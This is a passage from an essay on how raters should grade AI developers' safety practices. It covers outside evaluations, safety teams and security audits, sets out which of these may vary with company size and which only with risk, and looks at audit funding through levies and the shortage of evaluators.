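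The default rating should also depend on why a model hasn't been tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. That seems fair for a developer that turns evaluators away, but not for one that has asked several and found them all busy. If a company has no product and shows outsiders nothing, it is more honest to rate it "unknown" than to give it a number.

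### What can vary with size, practice by practice

| Practice | Can vary with size | Should vary only with risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Number of separate roles; use of contractors; length of documents | Which dangers a competent person has studied; whether someone independent can stop a release |
| Outside evaluation | Who pays; whether developers share a trial; length of the report | How deeply evaluators look; how independent they are; whether they finish before release |
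| Security | Number of controls; whether the company runs its own protected data centre or rents one | Which attackers it can stop |

A developer with 150 staff doesn't need a separate department for each danger. One biologist on contract may be enough to plan the biology tests, provided the tests are actually run. But a small staff doesn't justify making the person who can block a release less independent. Large companies don't set much of an example here. For having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 per cent and both Microsoft and the much smaller Cohere 25, and the median for the twelve companies was zero. A small developer could do better than most of them by giving a board member or an outside adviser written authority to stop a release.

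The depth of an outside evaluation should depend on the model's risk. B would need a level 2 audit, while C might not need an audit at all. A company's size could still determine how much it pays towards audits. Brundage and colleagues mention industry-wide levies as one way to fund auditors, and think that even a small levy could greatly expand the field. A levy of 0.01 per cent on a company with $10 billion in revenue would raise $1 million, which is about the lowest price for B's audit.

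But money won't produce evaluators immediately. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI for specialist non-profits and government institutes. Hashim and colleagues reported a White House deadline for hiring auditors, which will also make demand jump this month. If B has signed a contract but its auditor can't start until March, a rater could note that B has done what it can, but should leave B's shortfall unchanged until the auditor has finished.

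Security is the hardest of the three to grade, because companies disclose little about it. A rater could ask each company for a short statement from an auditor saying which level of attacker the company can stop, without details that would help a thief. The rater should probably insist on a level 2 audit, since level 1 auditors trust most of what a company tells them. If B reaches the required level with fewer controls than A, the rater should not mark it down.

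A rater should not expect a developer to secure weights it has already published, but should expect more testing before they are released. Otherwise, a developer with poor security could erase that shortfall from its rating by publishing its weights, even though this would make them available to the people that security is meant to keep out.
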